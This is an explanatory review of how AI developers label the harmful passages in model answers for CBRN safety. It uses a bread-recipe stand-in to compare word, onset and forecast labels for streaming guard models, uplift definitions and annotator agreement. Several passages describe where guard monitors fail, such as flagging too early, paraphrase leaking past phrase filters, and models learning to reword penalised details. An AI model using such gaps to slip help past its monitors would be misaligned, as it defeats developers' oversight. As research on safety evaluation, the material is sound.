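# Can dangerous help be located in specific passages of an AI model's answer?

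## What would it mean for dangerous help to sit in particular words?

Developers of large language models try to keep them from helping people do certain things, above all build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, so somebody has to decide which answers count as dangerous. The simplest way is to judge each answer as a whole. Researchers have also tried marking the sentences, phrases or single words that make an answer harmful. With such marks, software could cut an answer off at the right word, and developers could delete one line and keep the rest, or train a model on exactly where its answer went wrong. These uses all assume that the danger sits in particular words, but it may come from the way ordinary pieces of a procedure fit together.

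Bread makes a safe test case. Suppose that baking is the restricted subject, and that a model answers a request for help with these twenty words:

> Mix flour, water, salt and yeast. Let the dough rise two hours. Bake it at 230 degrees for thirty-five minutes.

Most people looking for the dangerous part would probably pick "230 degrees" because it is the most exact detail in the answer. Whether they are right depends on what they mean by "the dangerous part" and on who is reading the answer.

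### Labels on words and labels on answers

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. A span is any continuous stretch of an answer, from one word to several sentences. For example, "230 degrees" is a span, and so is the recipe's whole last sentence. A span label marks a span as having some property, such as being harmful. A whole-answer label is a single judgement on the complete answer and doesn't show which part led to that judgement. Either kind of label can be used as a training target, which is the label or score that a model learns to reproduce or optimise. The model being trained may be the one that writes the answers or a guard model, which is a separate model that classifies prompts or answers as harmful or not.

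A label attached to a token is often not a judgement of that token. *PGuard* (2026) describes a guard model that produces a risk score at every token, and each score covers all the text up to that point. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), which presents another guard, uses a label for the onset, the first point at which an answer counts as harmful. The training target is 0 for every token before the onset and 1 for every token from the onset on. (Answers whose harmfulness is disputed get no label and are left out of training.) If the onset in the recipe fell at "Bake", then "it" and "for" would also get a 1, though neither word gives any instruction by itself. Whole-answer labels cause a similar problem when developers copy them onto every earlier point in the text. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) point out in *Predict, Don't React* that this would mark openers such as "I" or "The" as unsafe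 whenever they begin an unsafe answer.

Much of the difficulty comes from dual-use knowledge, which serves both legitimate and harmful ends. According to *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (2026), the US Office of Technology Assessment coined the term in the 1990s for technologies that underlay weapons of mass destruction but also had peaceful purposes. Arms-control specialists now use it for technology with both civilian and military uses. In work on language models, it also describes requests. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) classes a prompt as dual-use when it looks legitimate but an answer with enough operational detail could do harm. *Blind Refusal* (2026), a study of models that refuse to help people get round unjust rules, applies the term to the knowledge itself if someone could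 take it from a helpful answer and use it to do harm in a completely different setting. A general method of opening locks would meet that test, but the fact that one particular gate doesn't shut would not.

### Uplift is a comparison

None of these labels measures uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with a model than with the other resources open to them. How well they do in both cases depends on who they are and what else they can find.

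Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, define uplift for weapons as the extra ability a non-expert gets from a model "relative to public tools alone". A study has to specify the kind of person, the sources available without the model, and the rule for deciding when a difference is large enough to matter. They also distinguish two effects that a single number would combine. Generative uplift compares people who write a plan from scratch with the model against people who write one without it. Revisionist uplift compares a person's existing plan with the same plan after the model has helped improve it. A model might do little for a cook who starts with nothing and a lot for one whose loaves keep coming out flat, or the reverse.

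*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main term because the word presupposes that people get better, when access to AI may leave them no better or make them worse. The paper recommends naming the system, the outcome, the population and the alternative every time. It also notes that developers use the word differently, and that OpenAI has applied it to changes between versions of a model without comparing human performance.

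The "without a model" side of the comparison is the harder one to define. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that some developers' risk thresholds compare AI help with what was online in a fixed past year, and others with whatever public tools exist today. A model's uplift shrinks as public tools improve, but only under the second kind of threshold. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, warns that search engines increasingly have AI built in, so a control group with only internet access may be getting AI help anyway.

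Who the user is matters as much. Anthropic's stated concern about its own models involved people with basic science and engineering backgrounds. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, expects states and similarly equipped groups to gain relatively less, because they can already do so much. A modest gain could still matter more in absolute terms for people with specialists, private data and automated laboratories. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) concludes that researchers should write down whom they are worried about and what that person is trying to do before deciding what counts as uplift.

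### What the recipe loses

Without the temperature, the last sentence reads "Bake it for thirty-five minutes", and a beginner with no other source has to guess. A home oven has a limited range and the baking time narrows it further, so the beginner may find the right temperature after one pale loaf and one burnt one. A beginner with a cookbook can look it up in perhaps a minute. In a field where each attempt takes months, or where the figure appears in no book, the same deletion would be a much greater obstacle. The value of the missing number depends on how hard it is to recover, which the answer itself doesn't show.

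If we keep all twenty words but shuffle the sentences, so that the recipe starts with the baking and ends with the rise, any label on a word or sentence still applies, because the wording hasn't changed. Most readers will correct the order at once, since dough has to exist before it can rise and "it" needs something to refer to. Three sentences have only six possible orders, most of which common sense rules out, but ten steps have more than three and a half million. When the right order isn't clear from the steps themselves, it may be the most valuable information in the answer, and no individual word contains it.

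Finally, someone who bakes every week would learn nothing from the original recipe. The uplift is about zero, even though an annotator (a person who labels text) would mark the same passages as before. A complete beginner may not manage to make a loaf, because the recipe gives no quantities, leaves out kneading, and doesn't specify that the temperature is in Celsius, which could mislead an American. A cook fills such gaps with tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and that is hard to put into words. So the twenty words are most useful to someone who can cook but has never made bread.

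### Three claims that come apart

Saying that the danger is in a particular passage may mean that people can point to the passage, that removing it would remove the help, or that training a model against it would produce the wanted behaviour. These claims need different evidence, and each can be true when the others are false.

Even if every annotator marks "230 degrees", a reader with a cookbook can still find the temperature. *Facts Without Rules* (2026) found the same gap between identifying words and removing information in an experiment with confidential business information. It tested a filter that deleted listed phrases from notes that AI agents passed to one another. Exact matches fell to 0 of 288 on two models, but a manual check still found notes that gave away the meaning in other words. The check covered only high-risk notes, so it gives no overall rate, but it shows that information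 can remain after the listed phrase is deleted.

Deleting a passage can also remove the help when annotators disagree about which passage contains it. If a beginner has only one bread recipe, deleting the yeast, the two-hour rise or the instruction to bake is enough to ruin the loaf. Three annotators who each mark a different one of these disagree completely, but each has found a passage whose deletion removes the help.

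Training can succeed even when the labels pass neither test. *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to pick out the harmful sentences in an answer, then labelled the nouns, verbs and adjectives in those sentences as harmful. That rule labels "dough" as harmful, though no reader would single it out and deleting it would barely hinder a cook. The guard model trained on these labels still scored above 0.95 on macro F1 (a measure that balances misses against false alarms, where 1 is perfect) after reading, on average, the first 18% of an answer.

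"Wanted behaviour" needs a more precise definition, though. For *NExT-Guard* (2026), annotators marked the unsafe tokens in 300 answers, chosen because their unsafe passages were easy to find. Li and colleagues' guard and another guard trained on token labels both tended to flag text before the marked passage began. These guards could judge whole answers well and still locate the unsafe passage poorly, even where people could identify it. *NExT-Guard* attributes the early flags to over-reaction to keywords, but the paper also presents a rival guard that needs no token labels.

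The model that writes the answers raises the same problem. If training punishes "230 degrees", the model may learn to write "a very hot oven", or to avoid temperatures when someone asks about pottery. It may also learn the wanted behaviour with no passage marked at all. Yuan and colleagues rewarded a model with the product of two whole-answer scores,

$$r = h \cdot s,$$

where *h* is helpfulness and *s* is safety, each between 0 and 1, so that a clearly unsafe answer earns nothing however helpful it is. In a controlled comparison on biology prompts, this model was about as safe as one trained to refuse, and its safe answers scored roughly half a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale.

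### Details or arrangement

There are two positions on where the help lies. The first is that a few critical details provide it. On this view, the outline of a dangerous procedure is often in textbooks, and people get stuck on a handful of specifics that are hard to find and slow to work out by trial and error. Yuan and colleagues tie uplift in biology to how detailed an answer is and how readily someone could act on it, and the policy they trained on lets a model give an overview while withholding the operational part. Researchers act on much the same view when they publish. *Chain of Risk* (2026), a study of unsafe reasoning in AI models, blacks out "directly operational substrings" in its examples and leaves the surrounding structure visible. The blacked-out text includes whole steps as well as particulars, so "details" here covers more than a number or two.

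The opposing view is that the help lies in how facts are selected and ordered, and in whether the set is complete. Each fact may be easy to find, but a non-expert doesn't know which facts matter, where each one goes, or when the list is complete. Gupta and colleagues worry about models that help someone turn "dispersed information into a coherent plan of action". When Anthropic tightened the safeguards on the model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it aimed them at "extended, end-to-end CBRN workflows", and explicitly not at "commonly available single pieces of information".

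Some evidence suggests that removing detail does not reliably make an answer safe. In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) sorted 20 models' answers to dual-use requests by the kind of help they gave. An automated grader judged 58% of the high-level answers unsafe, compared with 52% of the answers that did as the user asked and 19% of those that recast the request as a safer task and then answered that task concretely. The comparison is rough because the models determined when to stay general, and they may have done so on the riskier requests, which would raise the 58% figure. In a check on one model's dual-use answers, the grader also scored harm 0.71 points lower than human raters did, on a scale from 0 to 3. Finally, a high-level answer can still include a mechanism or a weak point, which someone who thinks the danger lies in critical details would count as such a detail.

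Both positions may be right about different readers. A practised cook who has never made bread may need only the temperature and the time, while someone who has never cooked needs to learn that dough has to rise, and when. The two sides disagree about what a given reader can't work out alone. Settling that takes experiments with people, which laboratories have begun to run.

Where the help lies affects what a test should measure. If it lies in the details, a tester can count the critical facts that a model gives away. If it lies in how those details are arranged, a model could get every fact right and still be little use, and a tester could only find this out from whole plans or real attempts. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* calls for separate measurements of finding information, planning, troubleshooting, doing the physical work and recovering from failure.

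Moderation also has a timing problem. As *SentGuard* (2026) explains, a guard that checks every token often has to judge text that breaks off midway, while a guard that waits for the complete answer can't step in before the model has finished. *SentGuard* checks at the end of each sentence, which suits danger that lies in one detail, such as a temperature. If it lies in the arrangement of the steps, no single sentence is objectionable, and the guard has to judge how much of the procedure the model has given so far. Kavumba and colleagues avoid having to locate the danger by training a guard to estimate how harmful the likely continuations are, so that "To bake bread, first you" would already score high. Their guard stepped in on time in 92.6% of unsafe answers, compared with 89.9% for a guard from the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) that looks for the point where an answer turns unsafe.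 However, that point fell in the first sentence in 91% of the test answers, so the result is weak evidence of how well the guard handles danger that builds up over a long procedure.

Where trainers locate dangerous help determines what a model learns to leave out. If the help lies in a few details, penalizing the passages that contain them leaves the model free to explain everything else. If it lies in how the information is arranged, a model trained with the same penalty will still give the full plan minus those details, and the gaps will show the reader what to look up.

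## How are harmful words and passages labelled?

Hardly anyone labels dangerous passages by hand on a large scale. The harmful answers in FineHarm, the dataset Li and colleagues built to train their guard, contain more than five million words, far too many for a person to mark. Researchers instead write a labelling procedure and have language models carry out most of it. The meaning of a label therefore depends on the details of that procedure, even on whether it treats a comma as the end of a sentence.

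FineHarm marks individual words. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* looks for the point at which an answer turns harmful, and Kavumba and colleagues estimate where an unfinished answer is heading. The three methods give quite different results for the twenty-word bread recipe, with baking again as the restricted subject.

### Marking words

Li and colleagues started with labels that applied to whole answers, not to specific words. They took harmful and benign answers from WildGuard, an existing safety dataset, and had an uncensored model (one retrained to stop refusing) write more harmful ones. Three moderation tools voted on the new answers. That left 14,064 harmful answers and 29,564 benign ones.

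The first method compared two versions of one model, an aligned version that refuses harmful requests and an uncensored version that doesn't. It ran the same harmful answer through both, recorded how likely each version was to produce each token, and marked the tokens where the two likelihoods were far apart, using a threshold of 0.5. The assumption was that a word only the uncensored version would write is probably harmful.

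This method might fail, as the recipe illustrates. An aligned model that refuses baking questions would be much less likely than its uncensored twin to open with "Mix", so "Mix" might get a mark. But after "Mix flour, water, salt and", both versions would give "yeast" a high probability, so the gap would be small. If the gap is a difference in probability, the oven temperature would go unmarked too. A token's gap can reach 0.5 only if at least one version gives the token a probability of 0.5 or more, and neither would give 230 that much when 200 and 220 are also plausible. So the method tends to miss tokens that are hard to guess, which are often the ones a reader most needs.

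They also asked GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, to make harmful answers benign by deleting as few words as possible and changing nothing else, and counted the deleted words as harmful. These words may not be what people mean by the dangerous part of an answer, because a model can delete the words that name the harm and leave the help in place. One worked example in the instructions cuts "insurance fraud or property theft" down to "insurance or property". The same treatment might remove "Bake" from the recipe, but a reader could still work out that step from the risen dough and the oven temperature. Another example drops the word "request" from a polite refusal that had nothing harmful in it.

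After going through the results by hand, Li and colleagues judged that neither method gave reasonable labels. They had noticed, though, that harmful intent showed up more in nouns, verbs and adjectives, which they call notional words, than in function words such as prepositions. The procedure they settled on has three steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into sentences and marks each one as harmful or harmless.
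2. A filter compares these marks with the whole-answer label. A harmful answer stays in the dataset only if it has at least one marked sentence, and a benign answer only if it has none.
3. Software that identifies parts of speech finds the notional words in each marked sentence. Those words get the harmful label.

If the model marks all three sentences of the recipe, the rule labels twelve of the twenty words as harmful: "mix", "flour", "water", "salt", "yeast", "let", "dough", "rise", "hours", "bake", "degrees" and "minutes". The paper's examples of notional and function words don't include numbers, so it isn't clear whether "two", "230" and "thirty-five" are labelled too. On a narrow reading, "230" isn't labelled harmful even though "degrees" is.

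The instructions for marking sentences probably matter more than the grammar. They tell the model to find the "most harmful and sensitive sentences" and to mark anything harmful or sensitive. Their example of a harmful sentence is only an introduction to detailed steps for hurting a public figure, and contains none of the steps. If baking were the harmful topic, the equivalent sentence would be "Here is how to bake bread at home:". That sentence doesn't explain how to bake, but "bake", "bread" and "home" would all enter the training data as harmful words.

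In harmful answers to harmful prompts, the procedure marked 46.0% of sentences and 32.8% of words. These answers average about 21 sentences and 416 words, so a typical one has roughly 136 marked words. If marked sentences are about as long as the others, around 71% of the words in a marked sentence are marked. FineHarm's word labels are therefore little more than sentence labels with the small words removed.

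The marked words are spread roughly evenly from the beginning of the answers to the end. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that a guard trained on them can't rely on memorised positions. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), which describes a family of guards from the Chinese company Ant Group, reports a strong positional bias in existing safety datasets, where most unsafe answers turn harmful near the start. Both findings can be true, because an answer that turns harmful in its first sentence and stays harmful until its last has marked words all the way through. The even spread therefore doesn't prevent a guard from learning to flag words early, especially when a few flagged words are enough to classify an answer as harmful. Li and colleagues' guard ends an answer once it has flagged a set number of tokens, four in the main results. If each word is one token, a guard that had learned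 the labels perfectly would stop the recipe after "salt", before the yeast.

The filter in the second step also has a large effect. The finished dataset has 12,837 harmful answers, 9% fewer than before, and 16,245 benign ones, 45% fewer. If the filter accounts for the whole drop, the sentence-marking model flagged something as harmful or sensitive in nearly half of the answers that had been labelled benign as a whole. Some of those answers may have contained a bad sentence, and the model may have wrongly flagged others because of their subject. A guard is neither trained nor tested on the removed answers. The filter would also remove a benign answer about the history of baking, which is the kind of answer a guard gets wrong in practice.

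### What the comparison of methods measured

To support their choice, Li and colleagues report macro F1 scores of 89.92 for the likelihood gap, 92.76 for deletion and 97.91 for the grammar rule. These scores appear to measure how well the finished guard classifies whole responses, rather than how well the marked words match those a person would mark. The comparison used the 1.5-billion-parameter version of the guard and scored benign and harmful responses separately. The row for the grammar rule is nearly identical to that guard's row in the main results, which the appendix says cover whole responses only.

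In the comparison, a guard trained on the grammar-rule labels classified complete answers better than one trained on either alternative. That is a reasonable basis for choosing a training method, but it doesn't show that the labels mark the right words. The evidence for that is the researchers' own reading of examples.

Ant Group's researchers also read examples and were less satisfied. The *SingProbe Technical Report* describes "substantial noise" in FineHarm's fine-grained labels but gives no rate. Its more basic objection is that harmfulness often comes from how words combine and from their context, so a single token has no stable label. For example, "salt" would be harmful in the recipe but harmless in almost any other sentence. Li and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation, that the rule may miss complex semantic and pragmatic factors.

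Word labels seem to work best when an answer keeps its harmful and harmless parts in separate sentences. In one of FineHarm's printed examples, a user asks a model to sort some numbers, write a poem about the ocean, explain how to break into someone's email and suggest a healthy breakfast (it suggests an omelette). According to Li and colleagues, the labels precisely mark the email part.

### Finding the onset

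The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives up on deciding which words are harmful and looks for a single place, the first token at which the answer counts as unsafe. The Qwen team began with answers that already had an unsafe whole-answer label. They cut each answer off after its first token, its second, and so on, and had several language models finish it from each cut. A continuation made this way is called a rollout. A guard that judges complete texts then read each finished answer. A cut-off point passes the rollout test if

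$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} u_j \ge 0.85,$$

where *k* is the number of rollouts and $u_j$ is 1 if the guard judges the *j*-th finished answer to be unsafe or "controversial" (a category for content whose harmfulness depends on context) and 0 otherwise. The team chose 85% because it agreed well with human annotations in pilot experiments.

Rollouts can wrongly mark a harmless opening as harmful, because a model may go on to write something harmful whatever the last word was. The team therefore added a check by a larger model, which reads only the text up to the cut and is instructed to judge it without predicting what comes next. The onset is the first token flagged by both the rollout test and this check. That token and every later one get the same label as the whole answer, and every earlier token is labelled safe.

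Suppose someone asks for a bread recipe and the answer begins "Mix flour, water". Nearly every continuation will be a full recipe, so the answer passes the rollout test within two or three words, and after that the label depends only on the judge model. "Mix flour, water" is probably not yet baking help. "Mix flour, water, salt and yeast" is a list of ingredients, which a strict judge might count as help and a lenient one might not. A lenient judge could give the label only at the oven temperature, "230", or even at "minutes", since a baker needs the time as well as the temperature. The procedure has to pick one word even though the recipe becomes usable gradually.

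Under the inheritance rule, everything after the point where the harm starts is also labelled unsafe, even if the answer moves on to an omelette. This does no damage in a guard that only stops the answer, because nothing after the stop matters. But the label is a poor guide for deleting the harmful passage and keeping the rest, because it doesn't show where the harm ends.

To test the guard, the Qwen team asked people to find the earliest sentence in which an answer becomes unsafe or controversial. The team used sentences because annotators often disagree about individual tokens. After removing answers with inconsistent annotations, they had 813 ordinary answers and 569 that included the model's written-out reasoning. In about 86.0% of the ordinary answers, the first token that the guard flagged fell inside the annotated sentence. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* uses a looser measure for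 the answers with reasoning. In about 66.8% of these, the guard caught the unsafe content within the first 128 tokens. The team says reasoning is harder for the guard because the text is informal and unstructured.

Removing the inconsistent cases makes sense for a clean answer key, but it also removes the answers whose onset is hardest to place. If one annotator put the recipe's onset in its first sentence and another in its last, the recipe would presumably have been dropped from the test. The 86.0% therefore applies only to answers whose onset annotators could agree on.

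### Forecasting the rest of the answer

Kavumba and colleagues do without a turning point. Their guard, StreamGuard, learns to predict how harmful the finished answer is likely to be, given the request *x* and the text so far, $y_{\le t}$. They define this expected harm as

$$V(x, y_{\le t}) = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{y} \sim q}\left[\,O(x,\; y_{\le t} \,\Vert\, \tilde{y})\,\right].$$

Here $\tilde{y}$ is a possible continuation, *q* is the mix of models that supplies the continuations, the double bar joins the continuation to the existing text, and *O* is a judge that scores the completed answer from 0 to 1. Nobody can average over every possible continuation, so they sample *M* of them and use the mean:

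$$\hat{v}_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} O(x,\; y_{\le t} \,\Vert\, \tilde{y}^{(m)}).$$

In the main version *M* is 16, with four rollouts from each of two Llama 3 models and two Qwen2.5 models. The judge is Qwen3Guard. (The last token of an answer is an exception and simply gets the whole-answer label.)

Kavumba and colleagues therefore start with almost the same data as the Qwen team, rollouts scored by a Qwen guard. The Qwen team converted the average into a yes-or-no label at a threshold of 85% and let another model override it, while Kavumba and colleagues keep the average. This changes the label on an opening like "To bake bread, first you". A judge that reads only those five words labels them safe because they contain no instructions, but the forecast is high because a recipe nearly always follows.

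How high it is depends on who writes the rollouts. Suppose that one model finishes the opening twenty times and produces a usable recipe in 17 of them. The label is

$$\frac{17}{20} = 0.85.$$

Another model refuses baking questions more often and produces a usable recipe only 8 times, so with that generator the label is

$$\frac{8}{20} = 0.40.$$

The request, the five words and the judge are the same in both cases. Pooling the two models gives 25 out of 40, or about 0.63, which is far from either model's own rate. The two models would also get different results on the Qwen team's rollout test, since 17 out of 20 only just passes and 8 out of 20 fails. If a model's true rate is exactly 85%, a fresh batch of twenty rollouts will, by chance, contain fewer than 17 usable recipes about a third of the time. But chance alone would very rarely produce a gap as wide as 17 against 8.

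Kavumba and colleagues acknowledge this and say that a good generator should neither make every opening look risky nor hide the risk by refusing. The guard trained with rollouts from Llama 3 8B alone stepped in on time in 93.8% of the Qwen team's 813 test answers, compared with 85.9% for the one trained with rollouts from Qwen2.5 7B alone. That difference is much bigger than the one between StreamGuard and its rival.

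The label also depends on how the rollout scores are combined. With the mean as the label, the guard was on time in 92.6% of cases and wrongly flagged 4.5% of a set of harmless answers that share vocabulary with unsafe requests. Those figures were 95.1% and 6.8% with the worst rollout's score, and 82.5% and 4.1% with the mildest. If the worst rollout sets the label, one usable recipe in twenty is enough to give "To bake bread, first you" a 1. Choosing a label therefore involves deciding how much weight to give an unlikely bad outcome, and reading the five words more carefully wouldn't settle that.

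### A test that rewards firing early

On the same 813 answers, StreamGuard's F1 was 97.5, against 95.9 for Qwen3Guard, and it missed 4.9% of the answers, against 7.9%. In numbers of answers, that is about 40 misses against 64. These look like two advantages but they are the same one. Every answer in the test is unsafe, so a false alarm is impossible and precision is always 100%. F1 then depends only on recall, the share *R* of unsafe answers that the guard catches:

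$$F_1 = \frac{2R}{1+R}.$$

With 4.9% missed, *R* is 0.951 and F1 comes to 0.975.

The annotated sentence is the first one in 91% of these answers, and Kavumba and colleagues count a flag as on time if it comes at or before the end of that sentence. A guard that flagged every answer as soon as it began, without reading it, would therefore miss nothing, always be on time, and have an F1 of 100. On the Qwen team's stricter measure, it would score a hit in 91% of answers, compared with 86.0% for the real guard. Only about 73 of the 813 answers have any text before the annotated sentence, so the test provides little evidence about whether a guard can wait for that sentence before flagging.

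StreamGuard wrongly flags 4.5% of the harmless answers, about the same as Qwen3Guard's 4.6%, so its extra catches don't seem to come from flagging too readily. But this rate only covers answers that stay harmless to the end. The harder case is an answer that starts with a harmless paragraph on the history of wheat and then gives a dangerous recipe, and neither test has many of those.

The *SingProbe Technical Report* introduces SingStreamBench, a test built around that case. Its designers put harmless background before unsafe answers, mixed unsafe questions with innocent ones, and wrote harmless endings for openings that had originally led to unsafe content. A language model then judged the first sentence of each answer, then the first two together, and so on, stopping when it judged the text unsafe. People checked the 210 examples in the core set by hand.

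Changing the test greatly changes how the guards compare. The report's score is how often a guard rates a randomly chosen harmful token above a randomly chosen harmless one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On FineHarm's labels, the larger of Ant Group's two main guards and the largest Qwen3Guard (counting "controversial" as unsafe) tied at 0.9549. On SingStreamBench, Ant Group's guard scored 0.9599 and Qwen3Guard scored 0.8684. That lead may be overstated, because Ant Group made both the test and the winning guard, and the model that labelled the test had also helped to label the guard's training data. But if even part of the gap is real, FineHarm's labels hid a difference in how well the two guards locate harm.

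### Labelling sentences

*SentGuard*, the guard that checks an answer at the end of each sentence, is also trained on labels for the text so far. Its dataset, StreamSafe, has about 62,000 entries. Roughly 9,000 are complete conversations, and the rest are cut off partway. An entry is labelled "safe" if the answer up to that point is benign, refuses, or discusses a risky subject without giving usable help. It is "unsafe" once clear harmful assistance has appeared, and "uncertain" if there are warning signs but not enough evidence.

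The label "uncertain" seems to suit half a recipe, and it could be valuable if the danger builds up over several steps. But the rule that produces the cut-off conversations doesn't use it. The rule takes the earliest sentence annotated as containing unsafe evidence, then labels everything before it safe and everything from that sentence on unsafe.

The software splits text at commas as well as full stops, so the recipe has five "sentences": "Mix flour,", "water,", "salt and yeast.", the rise and the baking. If the annotation names the baking step, the recipe gives three training examples. Two are labelled safe: everything up to "two hours", and a shorter piece chosen at random, such as "Mix flour, water,". The complete recipe is labelled unsafe. A longer answer would give as many as three more unsafe examples, taken from just after the switch from safe to unsafe. The labels therefore treat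 the ingredients and the rising time as harmless until the baking step is added. This fits the view that danger sits in critical details much better than the view that it lies in the arrangement.

The *SentGuard* team checked a subset of the labels themselves and recruited no outside annotators. They also required that an answer, once labelled unsafe, keep that label as it grows, unless someone corrects the earlier label. This is the Qwen team's inheritance rule applied to longer units.

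Averaged over five benchmarks, the guard caught 90.5% of unsafe answers within two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.41% of safe ones at some point. Commas count as sentence endings, so two sentences come to around 20 tokens in the team's data. The two sentences are counted from the start of the answer, not from the labelled switch, so a flag that comes before anything harmful still counts as a success. The false-alarm rate excludes these early flags because it covers only answers that are safe throughout.

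On one benchmark in *SentGuard*, a guard trained only on complete answers caught 53.87% of unsafe answers by the end of the first sentence, and adding cut-off answers to the training data raised this to 83.45%. The guard may have improved because it learned from the labels where harm begins, or simply because it became used to reading unfinished text. Training on cut-off answers whose labels switch from safe to unsafe in the wrong place would help to separate these explanations, but *SentGuard* doesn't report such a comparison.

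### The price of a label

Rollouts take a lot of computation. With 16 per token, a 400-token answer needs 6,400 continuations, and a judge has to read each one. The *SingProbe Technical Report* gives this as a reason for training on whole-answer labels instead. Kavumba and colleagues use fewer rollouts by labelling the beginning of a long answer densely and the rest only every few tokens, and they found that much sparser labels gave nearly the same results. This makes sense for a forecast, which changes slowly as an answer grows. Skipping tokens would be riskier for a procedure that has to find one exact word.

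Forecasts also transfer more easily between models. Models split text into tokens differently, so an onset recorded as "token 14" marks a different place in the text for another model. Kavumba and colleagues attach their numbers to stretches of text, and a small Gemma model trained on labels made for Llama's tokens missed only 3.5% of the 813 answers. An onset could also be stored as a position in the text, so the advantage comes partly from how positions are recorded.

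*NExT-Guard* points out that whenever a developer changes its safety policy or its definition of a risk, guards of this sort need new labels and new training. The labels behind *SentGuard* and the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* record a category of harm for unsafe text, such as violence or privacy, which might help if a developer dropped a whole category. But if a developer that had banned all help with baking decided to allow only flatbread, a category like "baking" would be too broad to show which labels had to change.

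### What a label of 1 means

By the end, all the methods would label most of the recipe harmful. They disagree more about the text before and after it. In the table, the example answer gives the bread recipe and then, like the answer in FineHarm, gives one for an omelette.

| Text | Word label (Li and colleagues) | Onset label (*Qwen3Guard Technical Report*) | Forecast (Kavumba and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
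| "To bake bread, first you" | "bake" and "bread" harmful, if the model marks the sentence | safe | 0.85 or 0.40, depending on the generator |
| "230 degrees" | "degrees" harmful, "230" unclear | unsafe, if the onset is here or earlier | close to 1 |
| The omelette | harmless | unsafe | close to 1 |

The forecast stays high through the omelette passage because the judge scores the complete answer, which already contains a bread recipe however it continues.

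A 1 from FineHarm means that the word belongs to a sentence that a model classified as harmful or sensitive. A 1 from the Qwen team means that the answer has already become harmful, possibly several paragraphs earlier. StreamGuard's number is a prediction about what certain models would go on to write, so using different models can change it even if the text stays the same. Anyone who wants to remove only the harmful part of an answer needs to know where the harm stops, and of the three, only FineHarm's word labels record that.

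## Do people mark the same passages?

Researchers usually check whether passage labels are right by asking several people to mark the same text separately and comparing the results. If everyone marks the same words, those words probably have the property the instructions describe. When people disagree, a guard trained on one person's labels will look wrong to the next person, however well it has learned them.

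### Two readers of one recipe

Suppose two annotators, Ana and Ben, read the twenty-word bread recipe, with baking again as the restricted subject. Both label the whole answer as teaching baking. When they mark the words responsible, Ana marks the six that give quantities ("two hours", "230 degrees" and "thirty-five minutes"). Ben marks all fourteen words of the last two sentences because he thinks a beginner needs whole steps.

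They treat twelve of the twenty words alike, since both mark Ana's six and both leave the first sentence alone. Their observed agreement is therefore 0.60. But two people marking words at random would also agree on some of them, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement that chance alone would produce, given how much each person marks. Ana marks 30% of the words and Ben marks 70%. At random, they would both mark a word 21% of the time and both leave it 21% of the time, so $p_e$ is 0.42 and

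$$\kappa = \frac{0.60 - 0.42}{1 - 0.42} \approx 0.31.$$

Ana and Ben's kappa is a little under a third, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. By convention, researchers call a kappa between about 0.4 and 0.6 moderate and one above 0.8 almost perfect, so this pair falls short of moderate. Their marks differ because Ana believes the help lies in the details and Ben believes it lies in the steps, not because either was careless.

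Kappa also depends on things unrelated to Ana and Ben's disagreement. Suppose the recipe sits in a longer answer, with 180 words on the history of bread that neither of them marks. Observed agreement rises to 0.96 and kappa to 0.58, though each has marked the same words as before. The choice of unit matters even more. If they label sentences instead of words, each marks the last two and leaves the first, and kappa is 1. The Qwen team's test used sentences for this reason, but sentence labels don't show which words in each sentence matter.

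### Measures for spans of any length

Kappa requires a fixed list of units that both people label. When annotators mark passages freely, there is no such list, because one may draw three short spans where another draws a single long one. Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) therefore reject kappa for their own comparison of people and language models in *LLMs as Span Annotators*. Researchers can still calculate it by treating every word or character as a unit, but the result combines disagreement about which passages matter with disagreement about where each begins and ends.

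A common alternative is overlap F1. If *A* is the set of words that Ana marks and *B* the set that Ben marks, then

$$P = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A|}, \qquad R = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|B|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

All six of Ana's words are among Ben's, so *P* is 1. Only six of Ben's fourteen are among Ana's, so *R* is 0.43, and F1 is 0.60. Words that neither of them marks don't count, so the history of bread makes no difference. (Adding unmarked text pushes kappa up towards this F1 but never past it.)

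Overlap can also mean something looser or stricter. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, count two spans as a match if they share a single character. Piano, Battistin and colleagues (2026), in *REMEDy*, a dataset of prompts with labelled passages, divide the words that two spans share by all the words that either one covers, and require at least a half. With each of Ben's sentences as one span, the same marks on the same recipe score anything from 0 to 1:

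| Measure | What counts as agreement | Ana and Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | the same decision about a word, corrected for chance | 0.31 |
| Word-overlap F1 | a word that both of them mark | 0.60 |
| Touching-span F1 | two spans that share at least one character | 1.00 |
| Half-overlap F1 | two spans that share at least half of the words they cover between them | 0 |

Real results also change with the overlap rule. Piano and colleagues tested their models on HateXplain, an older dataset in which people had marked the words that justify calling a post hateful. One model found 70% of the human spans under the half-overlap rule and 95% when a one-tenth overlap was enough. HateXplain's annotators had usually marked a word or a short phrase, as Ana does, while the model had learned to mark whole expressions, as Ben does.

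The gamma score tries to handle position and boundaries together. It pairs up two people's spans in the best way available, adds up how far the pairs differ in place and in category, and compares that total disorder with what chance would produce:

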